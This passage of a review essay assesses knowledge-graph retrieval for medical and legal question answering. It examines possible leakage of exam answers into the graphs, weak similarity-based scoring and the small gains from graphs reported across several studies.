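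If the team ran this prompt on the questions they later used for testing, the result is answer leakage, meaning that test answers reach the system through its knowledge source. For the question about the woman on chemotherapy, the extracting model would see the five drugs and the correct answer, metoclopramide, and might sensibly write (metoclopramide, contraindicated in, breast cancer). That triple is true, and any good drug graph should contain it, but it would be in this graph only because the exam includes a question about it. When the small model is then tested on that question, the search starts from "breast cancer" and the drug names, and finds a triple that another model wrote after seeing the correct answer.

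A pharmacy has no answer key for patients' future questions, and a graph built from a handbook or guideline will miss some of them, whereas leakage from test answers brings coverage close to 100%. Leakage can also hide errors in the source. If the official answer to a legal question relies on a statute that China has since repealed, a triple extracted from that answer would raise the test score but mislead a lawyer today.

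Several of the results are what leakage would produce. A single triple that contains the answer is easy to find by similarity to the question, and KG-RAG's simple lookup did nearly as well as the best method. On ExplainCPE, single facts also worked better than paths or subgraphs. The biggest CMB gain, 19 points, came on the graduate-entrance questions. Some of these are about political science, which a medical graph would not cover but a graph extracted from the questions could.

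None of this proves leakage. Even without it, a graph based on many exam questions would cover the syllabus better than one made for consultations, and most graduate-entrance questions are medical anyway. The 72-billion-parameter model's modest gain also counts against the most extreme suspicion, that the answers were easy to find in the graph. If they had been, a model that strong should have got fewer than 13% of the physicians' questions wrong.

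The graph may also have been built without the answers to the test questions. The team tested only 3,000 of the 280,839 questions in CMB-Exam, so they could easily have extracted the graph from the others. The same goes for ExplainCPE and JEC-QA. The sample prompt asks for "commonsense knowledge", so it was evidently written for CommonsenseQA, and the medical and legal versions might have left out the answers. However, the appendix describes the same method for all these sets. Extracting triples from a few thousand test questions would also have taken much less processing than extracting them from the full collections.

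Until someone establishes whether the answers leaked into the graphs, the exam results are best read as upper limits. On ExplainCPE, a graph built without the test questions would probably give a result between the average loss of 3 points and the average gain of 10. JEC-QA has no comparison with an outside graph, so the lower limit for its 22% cut in errors is unknown. If the answers did leak, the remaining errors are more worrying, because the model still got 27% of the legal questions wrong with a graph made from the exam itself.

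### A rerun that would decide it

The quickest check would be to search the graphs for the test answers. An early version of the paper linked to an anonymous repository for its data and code, but the fuller May 2025 version, which added the legal test, gives no link.

A rerun could measure the leakage directly by splitting the test questions at random into two halves, extracting a graph from only one half, and testing the model on both. If the gain comes from general knowledge in the graph, accuracy should rise by about the same amount on each half. It should rise much more on the half used to build the graph if the gain comes mainly from leaked answers. With all 3,000 CMB questions, and assuming that the graph changes about a fifth of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse, the margin of error on the difference between the two gains would be about 3 points. A margin that small could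 detect leakage that accounts for as little as a third of Pilot's average gain of 13.8 points.

The researchers would first have to remove near-identical questions. Practice books often reprint old exam questions with small changes, and both ExplainCPE and JEC-QA include practice material, so a question in one half may have a near-identical version in the other.

For a hospital or law office, the most useful version would use a graph built from textbooks, drug labels or statutes by people who have never seen the test. Such a graph will have gaps. *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks graph methods with incomplete knowledge and could be a model for testing with an incomplete graph.

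### MetaKGRAG, a follow-up with the same problem

Four of the same researchers and a new colleague later developed a method called MetaKGRAG. In *Towards Self-cognitive Exploration*, Yuan, Di and colleagues (2025) observe that most graph methods search once and never check what they found. Their example is a patient whose chest pain and indigestion get worse when lying down. A search that starts from "chest pain" moves on to angina and then to coronary artery disease, and never returns to the indigestion.

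MetaKGRAG checks each path for two faults. To find gaps, it takes every key concept c in the question and measures how close the path comes to it:

coverage(c) = the highest similarity between c and any entry on the path

If the coverage of a concept falls below a threshold, which worked best at about 0.6, the path has missed it. To find entries that lead away from the question, the software calculates

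support = α × (share of the question's concepts that the entry relates to) + (1 − α) × (similarity of the entry to the whole question)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The search then restarts from the most promising entry on the old path, with extra weight for entries close to the missing concepts and less weight for misleading ones. It stops when it finds no more faults, when the new path shares more than 80% of its entries with the old one, or after three rounds.

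| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B unaided | Qwen2.5-7B with MetaKGRAG | Qwen2.5-72B unaided | Qwen2.5-72B with MetaKGRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainCPE | 69.76% | 85.97% | 81.82% | 91.70% |
| JEC-QA | 65.06% | 77.10% | 80.13% | 88.49% |
| CMB, nurses | 80.96% | 91.78% | 89.80% | 96.54% |
| CMB, pharmacists | 77.56% | 91.58% | 90.08% | 98.79% |

On ExplainCPE, Qwen2.5-7B's errors fell by more than half. Most of the gain came from the graph rather than the repeated checking. Without the checking, the model still scored 78.51% on ExplainCPE, with more than half of the improvement intact, and 73.84% on JEC-QA, with nearly three quarters intact.

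But these results have the same weakness as the earlier ones. According to the appendix, the team used one consistent method to build the graphs "for all datasets", including JEC-QA. The appendix includes the same prompt, with its blank for the correct answer, and doesn't mention keeping test questions separate. A score of 98.79% on the pharmacists' questions leaves about six errors in 500. Excellent retrieval could explain this, but a better search would also find more leaked answers, and we can't tell the two apart from the test results.

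In the paper's worked example, an exam question asks which of four statements about Alzheimer's drugs is wrong. One option is that cholinesterase inhibitors, the class that includes donepezil, can increase the risk of stomach bleeding. The wrong statement is that donepezil is suitable for use with NSAIDs, a group of common painkillers. MetaKGRAG finds a path from donepezil to its drug class, then to stomach acid, NSAIDs and bleeding. These facts are in pharmacology textbooks, but the path also follows the question's options closely, as it would if a model had written the triples from that question.

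The follow-up also includes a consultation set, webMedQA, made up of patients' questions from Chinese health websites and the replies to them. The team again extracted the graph from the dataset itself. Every graph method scored higher than every unaided model on similarity to the reference replies, whereas on CMCQA, with an outside graph, no method had beaten the unaided model. The two sets differ in other ways, since webMedQA has single questions and CMCQA has conversations over several turns. But if the extraction prompt included the website's replies, the graph would have given the models some of the wording they were scored against.

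A few figures in the follow-up also need explaining. It reports the same unaided score on ExplainCPE for Qwen2.5-72B, 81.82%, as the first study reported for the older Qwen2-72B. On JEC-QA, switching off only the check for missing concepts reduced accuracy to 71.62%, lower than with no checking at all. Partial checking might reduce accuracy, or the difference of about ten questions might be chance, but Yuan and colleagues do not discuss it.

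### What the consultation scores measure

Free-text replies have no answer key, so the first study scored them by their resemblance to a reference reply. One measure, BERTScore, represents each word as an embedding and looks for the most similar word in the other text. Precision (P) is the average similarity for the words in the model's reply, recall (R) is the average for the words in the reference, and F1 combines them:

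F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A second measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between.

On the multi-turn consultations in CMCQA, Qwen1.5-7B had an F1 of 69.00 unaided and scored lower with all six graph methods, from 65.46 (MindMap) to 68.48 (KG-GPT). Yuan and colleagues conclude that the potential of graph retrieval in clinical settings needs further study. That is fair, but the lower scores are weaker evidence against graph retrieval than they seem, because F1 hardly separates good replies from bad ones here. GPT-4o scored 68.74, slightly below the unaided Qwen1.5-7B. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, scored 68.14 even though its replies shared almost no words with the doctors' (its ROUGE-L was 3.5, compared with 8.9 for Qwen1.5-7B). It may have replied in English. If replies in the wrong language can score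 within a point of Qwen1.5-7B's, the half-point drop with KG-GPT means very little.

The scores on GenMedGPT-5K are just as hard to believe. Llama2-7B, a model from 2023, had an F1 of 62.96, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 61.29, GPT-4o at 61.01 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 59.87. On ROUGE-L, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Llama2-7B (12.6 to 12.2), but Claude and Gemini scored lower. The most likely reason is style. The reference replies are short and follow a pattern, so a longer and more careful answer contains more words that don't match the reference.

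Style could also explain the gain from the graph on this test set. Pilot raised Llama2-7B's F1 from 62.96 to 65.09 and its ROUGE-L from 12.2 to 17.9, using the MindMap prompt, which has the model lay out its reasoning as a structured map. When the model received the same kind of retrieved paths without this prompt, F1 was 61.89 and ROUGE-L was 10.9, both lower than with no graph. The retrieved facts alone therefore did not bring the replies closer to the references, and scores improved only when the prompt changed how the model wrote.

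Larger language models from the same families as the small ones also graded the replies. Llama2-70B graded the English replies and Qwen2-72B the Chinese ones. On GenMedGPT-5K, Llama2-7B with retrieved paths and no special prompt scored 99.29 out of 100 for correctness. On CMCQA, the small Qwen model whose F1 score had fallen scored 100 on all four graded qualities when it used single facts. No 7-billion-parameter model of that generation gave medical advice that was 99% correct, so the grading must have been too lenient to detect most medical errors.

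The grades for CMCQA all fit whole numbers out of 305, although the test set had 500 conversations. The grader seems to have marked each reply as pass or fail, and about 200 conversations appear to be missing from the results without explanation in the paper.

The best prompt depends on which kind of score is used. On GenMedGPT-5K, adding the MindMap prompt to retrieved paths raised F1 by 3 points but lowered the grade for completeness from 98 to 81. A doctor's blind review of a hundred replies from each version could be a better test of their safety than either score.

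### Query expansion, single facts and elaborate prompts

The study also varied parts of the methods, and these tests may be more useful to a developer than the ranking of the six methods. On ExplainCPE with the purpose-built graph, searching with only the original question gave 66.80% accuracy. Adding the question's main idea, as Pilot does, raised it to 73.26%. RoK, which expands the search with names from the model's own reasoning, scored 74.63%, and KG-GPT, which splits the question into clauses, scored 63.69%. RoK and KG-GPT also differ from Pilot in other ways, so only the gain from 66.80% to 73.26% isolates the effect of changing the search. Splitting the question did slightly better than the alternatives on the long CMCQA conversations, but by less than one point, which is too small a difference to be meaningful on that measure.

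Exam accuracy shows more clearly how to present the facts. The table lists Qwen1.5-7B's accuracy on ExplainCPE with single facts, paths or subgraphs, and with four kinds of instruction.

| Retrieved material | No special prompt | Reason step by step | Compare several lines of reasoning | Draw a mind map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 73.26% | 69.83% | 65.91% | 59.50% |
| Paths | 63.22% | 58.68% | 56.20% | 55.37% |
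| Subgraphs | 66.74% | 63.22% | 61.16% | 56.20% |

Every elaborate prompt lowered accuracy, and the most elaborate lowered it most. Five of the twelve combinations scored below the unaided model's 60.08%, even with a graph made for the exam. A small model with 4-bit compression probably strays from the question when it also has to follow a complicated format. The mind-map prompt, which produced the highest F1 on GenMedGPT-5K, had the lowest accuracy on this exam, which has an answer key.

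The advantage of single facts is less certain. Nishida and colleagues found instead that single triples scored far below entries shown with their neighbours. Their questions asked for lists of chemicals or diseases, which no single triple could supply, whereas an exam question often depends on one fact. Leakage would also favour single facts, because a triple extracted from an exam question and its answer can answer that question without its neighbours. This evidence is enough for a developer to adopt plain instructions, but single facts should be tested against subgraphs again with a graph that contains no exam answers.

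## Other tests on medical exam questions

Yuan and colleagues reported exam gains from graphs that may have contained the exam answers. Other teams have used graphs from textbooks, research papers or UMLS, mostly to answer MedQA questions. Several also tested their systems with only the graph removed. In those tests, the graph added between zero and six points of accuracy for small open-weight models.

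### Four reported gains

*Agentic Medical Knowledge Graphs Enhance Medical Question Answering* (Rezaei, Saadati Fard and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AMG-RAG. A language model searches PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for the medical terms in a question. It writes triples from the results and rates each one from 1 to 10, and the system drops those rated below 8. A path's confidence is the product of its triples' ratings, each divided by 10. A path of two triples rated 8.5 therefore has a confidence of 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72, which is below the threshold even though each triple passed on its own.

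In *Hybrid-IR*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3-8B to extract a knowledge graph from 18 medical textbooks. Their system splits an exam question into three smaller questions, searches the graph and the text for each, and answers them. It then writes new questions to fill the gaps, repeating the process for three rounds. In one example, a man becomes agitated and sensitive to light after exploring caves in Mexico, and the question asks how the virus reached his brain. In the first round, the system connects caves to bats and bats to rabies. In the second, it finds that rabies travels along nerve fibres.

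*MedJudgeRAG* (Seo, Cho and Kim, 2026) starts from ordinary text retrieval. The model reads five documents, writes a small graph of the facts that distinguish the options, and labels each option as supported, contradicted or undecided. It picks a supported option if there is one and otherwise rules out the contradicted ones. If every option is undecided, it answers from what it learned in training.

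The fourth method, in *Relation-aware dynamic knowledge subgraph enhanced large language models* (Ma, Di and colleagues, 2026), takes a subgraph of UMLS for each answer option and converts it into numbers with a small neural network. It then merges those numbers with the language model's internal representation of the option, so the model never receives the triples themselves.

| Method | Model | Graph source | Test set | Unaided | Text retrieval | With graph |
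|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMG-RAG | GPT-4o-mini (size unpublished) | PubMed searches | MedQA, test part | 67.2% | 64.3–68.3% | 73.9% |
| AMG-RAG | Llama 3.1, 8B | PubMed searches | MedQA, test part | 62.6% | – | 66.5% |
| Hybrid-IR | Llama 3, 8B | 18 textbooks | MedQA, development part | 57.7% | 56.4% (one search), 71.8% (repeated) | 72.2% |
| MedJudgeRAG | Mistral, 7B | Documents retrieved for the question | MedQA, test part | 52.6% | 50.6% | 59.5% |
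| MedJudgeRAG | Llama 3, 8B | Documents retrieved for the question | MedQA, test part | 60.6% | 49.9% | 63.9% |
| Relation-aware subgraphs | Llama 3, 8B | UMLS | MedQA | 49.6% | – | 62.9% |
| Relation-aware subgraphs | Qwen1.5, 7B | UMLS | MedQA | 58.0% | – | 62.8% |

The scores without retrieval need as much scrutiny as the gains, because they differ between studies even for the same model. Three of the studies tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct without retrieval and measured 49.6%, 57.7% and 60.6%. Part of the spread probably comes from how much reasoning each team allowed. Seo and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning of up to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text, often words), while Ma and colleagues set a limit of 128. The 13-point gain that Ma and colleagues reported brought the model to only about two points above the score Seo and colleagues measured without retrieval.

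AMG-RAG has a worse problem of this kind. Rezaei and colleagues describe GPT-4o-mini as having about 8 billion parameters and on that basis report beating models 10 to 100 times larger, but OpenAI has not published the model's size. Wan and colleagues measured GPT-4o-mini at 80.3% on MedQA without retrieval, six points higher than Rezaei and colleagues got with the graph. The 67.2% in the table is the score of the AMG-RAG software with its graph removed, so the rest of the software seems to have lowered the model's score.

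### Taking out only the graph

The next table splits each gain for the 8-billion-parameter Llama models into the part that remained without the graph and the part the graph added.

| Method | Total gain (points) | Without the graph | Added by the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid-IR | 14.5 | 14.1, from repeated text retrieval | 0.4 |
| Relation-aware subgraphs | 13.3 | 11.8, from further training | 1.5 |
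| MedJudgeRAG, best version | 6.3 | 1.7, from further training | 4.6 |
| AMG-RAG | 3.9 | – | Up to 3.9, including the PubMed search |

Nearly all of Hybrid-IR's gain comes from asking more questions. It asks three rounds of three smaller questions, which takes at least 13 calls to the model instead of one. i-MedRAG, an older method that does much the same with text alone, scored 71.8%. The graph helped somewhat more on the other two test sets, adding 2.4 and 3.5 points. GPT-4o-mini scored 80.3% unaided, 78.5% with a single graph search, and 76.4% with repeated graph search without text. The full combination of text and graph search scored 82.9% and was the only version with a graph to beat the unaided model. Repeated text search alone scored 80.5%.

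Most of the relation-aware method's gain came from ordinary further training on exam questions, which raised Llama's score from 49.6% to 58.7% without any graph. Adding the subgraphs raised it to 60.6%. With Qwen, the subgraphs added about three points. The full method also includes a component that adjusts the model's calculations for each answer option, and this helped even without the subgraphs. Training used four data-centre graphics cards, which few hospitals own, but running the trained model takes far less hardware.

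Ma and colleagues also checked how well the graph alone points to the right option. For each medical concept in an option, they counted the steps d to the nearest concept in the question and calculated

support = 1 / (1 + d), or 0 if d is more than 2

and then averaged over the option's concepts. On MedQA, correct options had an average support of 0.69 and wrong ones 0.45. But when Llama answered wrongly, the option it chose had more support (0.64) than the correct one (0.57). In other words, the model tended to fail where the graph also favoured the wrong option.

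The way they prepared UMLS makes such failures likely. They kept five broad types of relation, such as "parent", "narrower" and "other", and discarded the finer labels. In the resulting graph, a drug is equally close to the disease it treats and to one in which it is dangerous. For the woman on chemotherapy, metoclopramide would get full credit for its link to nausea, and a link to breast cancer would also count in its favour.

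MedJudgeRAG reports the largest gain from a graph, but unexpectedly, the models did best when they trained with graphs and then answered without writing one. Seo and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write graphs and reasoning for 5,500 training questions and trained the small models on the 3,562 that passed their checks. Llama scored 62.3% when trained on the same reasoning with every mention of the graph removed. When trained with the graph, it scored 63.9% if it wrote a graph before each answer and 66.9% if it went straight to judging the options. Mistral also did best when it skipped the graph, scoring 60.9%, against 55.2% for the version trained without graphs.

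Training with graphs helped, but having the model write a graph during the test interfered with answering. Writing one is a long and error-prone task for a small model. In one training setup, Mistral chose no option on 121 of the 1,273 questions, nearly always because it never finished the graph. The 4.6-point benefit for Llama is probably somewhat overstated, since the team reports the best of five training settings with graphs and had only one setting without them. In another of the five, the benefit was one point.

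(Text retrieval lowered both models' scores in this study, by as much as 11 points for Llama. A graph method that beats text retrieval by 17 points may therefore beat the unaided model by only six.)

### Checking for exam answers in the graph

None of these four studies took its graph from the test questions. The Hybrid-IR graph comes from textbooks that American medical students use to prepare for the exam, so it probably covers the exam better than a hospital could expect a graph to cover its own questions, but this isn't leakage. UMLS is a general vocabulary. AMG-RAG searches PubMed while it answers, and research abstracts rarely contain exam answer keys. In a hospital, these live searches would raise the same privacy problem as querying a graph online. They also take about 5 to 6 seconds per question, compared with 1.2 seconds when the graph is ready beforehand.

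MedJudgeRAG learns from exam questions, so it needed more care. Seo and colleagues used only the training part of each collection, kept the correct answer out of GPT-5.1's instructions, and removed explanations that revealed the answer. They then used the answer key to discard wrong explanations, which is legitimate for training questions.

A fifth study, *VectorGraphRAG* (Giarelis, Mastrokostas and Karacapilidis, 2025), used MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini about 120,000 training questions with their correct answers and had it write one triple from each. They then let five open models use these triples to answer 2,816 questions from a separate part of the collection. If some questions appear in both parts in nearly the same words, the triples contain their answers.

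Even with that possible advantage, the graph added only 1.8 to 5.5 points. The best method of Yuan and colleagues gained 13.8 points on average on CMB-Exam, where the graph may have covered the test questions themselves. The comparison is loose because the exams, models and methods differ, but leakage would make the CMB-Exam gain larger.

Giarelis and colleagues also report findings useful to anyone with a single 12-gigabyte graphics card. Four-bit compression lowered Llama 3.1's score by only 0.1 points. Accuracy was highest with 300 triples in the prompt and fell back to the unaided level with 600.

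### Small models answering in Japanese

In *Exploring the Role of Knowledge Graph-Based RAG in Japanese Medical Question Answering*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a small local model with a knowledge graph in another language, a combination that hospitals outside the English-speaking world are likely to face. They translated 1,227 English health questions into Japanese. For each question, a model picked out up to four medical terms and translated them into English, and software looked them up in UMLS. A ranking model chose the most relevant triples, and a language model rewrote these as Japanese sentences for the prompt.

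The questions require free-text answers, so the scores measure similarity to a reference answer and have the same weaknesses as in the consultation tests. The table shows results for the 504 medical questions written by experts.

| Model | ROUGE-L, unaided | ROUGE-L, with graph | BERTScore, unaided | BERTScore, with graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7B | 20.2 | 17.6 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 19.5 | 20.6 | 75.4 | 75.0 |
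| Llama 3.1, 8B | 18.5 | 18.0 | 74.4 | 72.4 |
| Llama 3 ELYZA, 8B (trained for Japanese) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 9.2 | 13.9 | 65.1 | 69.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.8 | 26.2 | 78.7 | 78.5 |

Mistral and Llama 3.1 did worse with the graph on all three question sets. Only Phi-4 clearly improved, and its replies without the graph were so unlike the reference answers that their style or format may have been the main problem.

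Chen and colleagues explain the weak results with two examples. In the first, someone asks which vegetables to avoid while taking warfarin. Three of the retrieved facts were that warfarin lowers clotting factors, belongs to the coumarin group, and is the active ingredient of a 3 mg tablet. Chen and colleagues call the retrieved knowledge helpful but redundant, because most models already had it. But none of those three facts mentions vitamin K, which the answer depends on. The model still named vitamin K, kale and spinach, evidently from its training.

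The question in the second example is whether antibiotics help against viral diseases. The search returned facts about bacterial infections, including "bacterial infections are classified as liver abscesses", which is false and probably a true triple written backwards. The model still answered correctly that antibiotics don't work on viruses. In both examples, the retrieved facts were useless and didn't change whether the answer was right.

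In an example from *KGRAG-Ex* (Balanos, Chasanis and colleagues, 2025), the model's answer did depend on the graph. A multiple-choice question asks how to classify a baby whose missing kidneys led to too little amniotic fluid, which left the lungs underdeveloped. Doctors call such a chain of consequences a "sequence". The graph search found a path that linked the lung problem to the lack of fluid through high blood pressure in the lungs. This path was on topic but irrelevant to the classification, and the model chose "association". When the researchers deleted the blood pressure entry from the path, the model switched to "sequence".

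### Facts the model knows and facts that are new to it

A graph can only correct a model's answer if it supplies information the model lacks. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested this directly in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*. A *Nature Medicine* study in which general models outperformed specialised clinical tools prompted their work. They ran four closed OpenAI models on MedQA with PrimeKG, and then on questions about invented drugs and diseases.

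They tried two kinds of retrieval on MedQA. The simple version found the entries most similar to the question and added the triples around them. In the elaborate version, GPT-4.1 linked the question to entries in the graph, wrote a database query, and corrected it up to twice if the query failed or returned nothing. They used the elaborate version for the invented questions.

| Model | MedQA, unaided | MedQA, simple retrieval | MedQA, written queries | Invented facts, unaided | Invented facts, written queries |
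|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% | 23.3% | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% | 22.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 23.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 21.3% | 100% |

On MedQA, no score rose or fell by more than 3.4 points. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 150 questions, so the largest change would be five questions. On the questions about invented facts, the models were guessing among four options without the graph, and using it raised their scores to nearly 100%.

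In an early trial with eight questions, the graph seemed to help the weakest model by 25 points and hurt the strongest by 12.5. Each answer was worth 12.5 points, so this pattern came from just three answers. It disappeared when the team used 200 questions.

They then combined 24 textbook facts about which drug treats which disease with 80 invented ones in one graph. All four models answered every textbook question correctly without the graph, so it could not improve those scores. On questions about the invented facts, they scored between 22.5% and 32.5% without the graph and 100% with it. A fixed lookup program with no language model also scored 100% on both kinds of question.

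In another test, ordinary text worked as well as the graph. The test used 40 invented facts that appeared only in written drug descriptions. The models answered all 80 questions correctly, both when the team put the right description in the prompt and when a model first turned the descriptions into triples. Using the graph halved the number of model calls, from 80 to 40, because the lookup program could answer repeat questions about the same drug. Because the test didn't require searching for the right description, it compares the two formats, not the two kinds of retrieval.

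Mandarapu and Kunkunuru took 13 drugs that the FDA approved in 2026, after most of the models had finished training, and asked the models which one treats a given condition. The unaided models still got about 84% right. The drug names may have helped, because they often have a standard ending that indicates the type of drug, such as "-trelvir" which suggests an antiviral for COVID-19. The models consistently failed on only one drug, pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer. They got it right in one of 12 unaided attempts, whereas the graph supplied the answer.

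Drug names can't be the whole explanation. The models also matched tividenofusp alfa to Hunter syndrome, a rare inherited disease, 83% of the time, although there is little in the drug's name to suggest the disease. Drug companies usually publish trial results years before approval, so the models' training data may have included information about the drug. A recent approval date therefore doesn't reliably show that a fact is new to a model.

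### Why the graph did not help on MedQA

Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that a graph helps only with facts that a model has not learned and cannot work out. This explains the results on invented facts well, but not all of the MedQA result. GPT-4.1-nano got 43 of the 150 questions wrong unaided and 41 wrong with written queries. Those errors must have come from poor reasoning if the model knew all the deciding facts, but if it lacked some of them, the graph should have helped, and it made little difference.

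The study can't tell these apart because it didn't measure coverage. The queries returned something for 82% of the questions, but not necessarily the deciding fact. The invented questions had complete coverage by design, and each needed one simple lookup. MedQA questions describe a patient and usually require a diagnosis first. So the two tests differ in coverage and difficulty as well as in whether the facts were new. The mixed test avoids this problem, but models that already score 100% on the textbook facts have no room to improve.

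The study is also limited as a guide to choosing a small local model, because all four models were closed and GPT-4.1 wrote the queries for all of them, including GPT-4.1-nano. The samples of 150 to 200 questions have margins of error of 4 to 7 points, so the study could have missed a gain of the size that other teams report. The authors work for Samyama, a company that sells graph databases, and they used its database. The company has no obvious reason to publish a failure on MedQA, which makes that result more believable, but the advice to use graphs for private data is more in its commercial interest.

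### Does a small open model already know it?

A model with 1 to 8 billion parameters stores fewer medical facts than GPT-5.2, so a public graph should contain more facts that it lacks. If missing facts caused most of its errors and the graph contained those facts, using the graph should raise accuracy steeply. The next table shows how small open models performed with a graph but without further training or repeated rounds of questions.

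| Study and test set | Model | Unaided | With graph | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues, MedQA | Llama 3, 8B | 57.7% | 57.8–60.3% (three methods) | 0–6% |
| Rezaei and colleagues, MedQA | Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.6% | 66.5% | 10% |
| Giarelis and colleagues, MedMCQA | Llama 3.1, 8B | 55.3% | 57.0% | 4% |
| Giarelis and colleagues, MedMCQA | Gemma 2, 9B | 53.9% | 57.4% | 8% |
| Giarelis and colleagues, MedMCQA | Falcon 3, 10B | 52.6% | 57.1% | 10% |
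| Giarelis and colleagues, MedMCQA | Ministral, 8B | 48.0% | 50.5% | 5% |
| Giarelis and colleagues, MedMCQA | Command R, 7B | 39.7% | 45.2% | 9% |

Small models seem to gain a little more than the closed ones, but the graph removed at most a tenth of their errors. The weakest model, Command R, gained the most points, and the strongest in that study, Llama 3.1, gained the fewest. This fits the idea that weaker models have more to gain from a graph, though Falcon fits it less well because it started nearly as high as Llama and gained more than twice as much. None of these models had fewer than 7 billion parameters, so any conclusion about 1- to 3-billion-parameter models is a guess from the trend.

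The model's existing knowledge is therefore only part of the reason that graphs help so little on these exams. Small models know less, but they are also worse at using what they retrieve. In Alkiek and colleagues' tests, many errors remained even when the prompt stated the deciding fact. Small models also recall many facts on some attempts but not on others. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that they tested only the two extremes, invented facts and textbook facts, and nothing in between.

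A hospital can run a small test to find out whether its model lacks facts or fails to apply them. For each exam-style question the model gets wrong, a pharmacist identifies the deciding fact and asks the model about it directly, without the patient's story, in a question such as "Is metoclopramide safe in breast cancer?" If the model answers correctly several times in a row, it had learned the fact but failed to apply it, and a graph is unlikely to help. If it answers wrongly and the fact is in the graph, retrieval could help. If the fact isn't in the graph either, the hospital needs to improve the graph before working on the search.

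Mandarapu and Kunkunuru expect graphs to help with facts that are new to models of every size, such as which drugs a hospital stocks, its dosing rules, or a patient's recent kidney function. They leave a test on a real private clinical graph to future work, so their evidence for this still comes from made-up drugs and one-step questions.

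## Other tests on patient and clinician questions

Exam questions describe a complete case and list the possible answers, but patients' questions usually do neither. Five more studies tested knowledge graphs on questions about patient care. Only one is known to have used small open-weight models, and its questions were true/false and multiple-choice, as in an exam. The other four asked for free-text answers but used a hosted model or a local one of unknown size.

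### What changes without answer options

Without answer options, the search can use only the patient's own words, which may include no medical terms. Prabha, Collaco and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, built a graph from advice for people recovering from surgery. The question "can I have a bath?" did not match the graph's entry for shower restrictions, and "my scar is itchy" did not match "wound pruritus", the medical name for the same complaint.

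People also leave out information the search needs. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Clinical Decision Support*, the study of a rare hormone disorder, some of the ten doctors were unsure what to ask and got nothing useful, even though the graph contained the answer. Nearly all the doctors had only one to three years of experience, but patients would presumably find it even harder to know what to ask.

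Scoring has to change too, because a reply can be true and still do harm by leaving something out. Advice to rest and raise a swollen leg is reasonable for ordinary swelling, but a patient with a blood clot who follows only that advice could die.

Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, built omission into their scoring rules. They collected patients' questions and follow-ups from a Reddit forum where verified health professionals reply. A model's answer counted as fully correct only if it included any warning signs the physician had mentioned and conveyed the same urgency. GPT-5, the best of five models, met that standard on 41% of 948 questions and was plainly wrong on 11%. The remaining 48% were relevant but had a significant fault, such as a missing warning or too much reassurance. Brevity wasn't the cause, since GPT-5's replies were about six times as long as the physicians'.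 (None of the models used retrieval, and GPT-4o did the grading, so the exact shares are uncertain.)

### Five graphs and the models that used them

The other three studies each cover one condition. *Reducing Hallucinations in Medical AI* (Lecu, Groza and Hawizy, 2025) describes a graph built on age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. *GraphRAG-Enabled Local Large Language Model for Gestational Diabetes Mellitus* (Evangelista, Ruba and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for diabetes that first appears in pregnancy. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers ready-made traditional Chinese medicines for children with flu.

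| Study | Answering model | Graph | Questions | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecu and colleagues | Eight models, including open ones from 1 to 70 billion parameters | Over 43,200 relations from about 5,000 research abstracts | 3,000, including true/false and multiple choice | Accuracy |
| Evangelista and colleagues | A local model, name and size not given | About 2,750 entries and 5,800 relations from 1,212 articles | 20, free text | Text-similarity scores; two medical reviewers for relevance |
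| Prabha and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, hosted | Extracted by fixed rules from recovery advice | 250, free text | Three blinded clinicians; Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek-Flash, hosted | 3,211 entries and 19,671 relations from 142 publications | 80, free text | Three blinded clinicians |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Clinical Decision Support* | GPT-4o-mini, hosted | 160 entries and 252 relations, entered by hand | 10, free text, plus three simulated cases | Automated scores; comparison with the known diagnoses |

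None of the five tested its system with real patients, and none measured how answers changed over a conversation.

The macular degeneration study reports large gains for small models. SmolLM3-3B rose from 78.2% to 95.6% on true/false questions that needed one fact, cutting its errors by about 80%. Mistral-7B rose from 45% to 76% on multiple-choice questions that needed several facts. Models with 70 billion parameters gained little because they already scored 97% to 98%.

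On MedQA and MedMCQA, by contrast, graphs removed at most a tenth of small models' errors. Coverage probably explains much of the difference. If SmolLM3-3B was equally accurate on covered and uncovered questions before retrieval, the graph must have contained the deciding fact for at least 80% of the questions, which is plausible when the graph and the test both concern one disease. An eye clinic could perhaps match that coverage for a narrow list of questions, but its patients would also ask about their other illnesses and drugs. A true/false question also supplies the statement to check, so the model doesn't have to decide what a patient needs to know.

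The gestational diabetes prototype is much weaker evidence. Evangelista and colleagues report a BLEU score of 0.99. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with a reference answer, and identical texts score 1. Two doctors answering the same question independently would not score near 0.99, so the replies and the reference answers probably came from the same source. The researchers attribute the high scores to a small, curated test set, but its small size (20 prompts) would not make independently written answers match.

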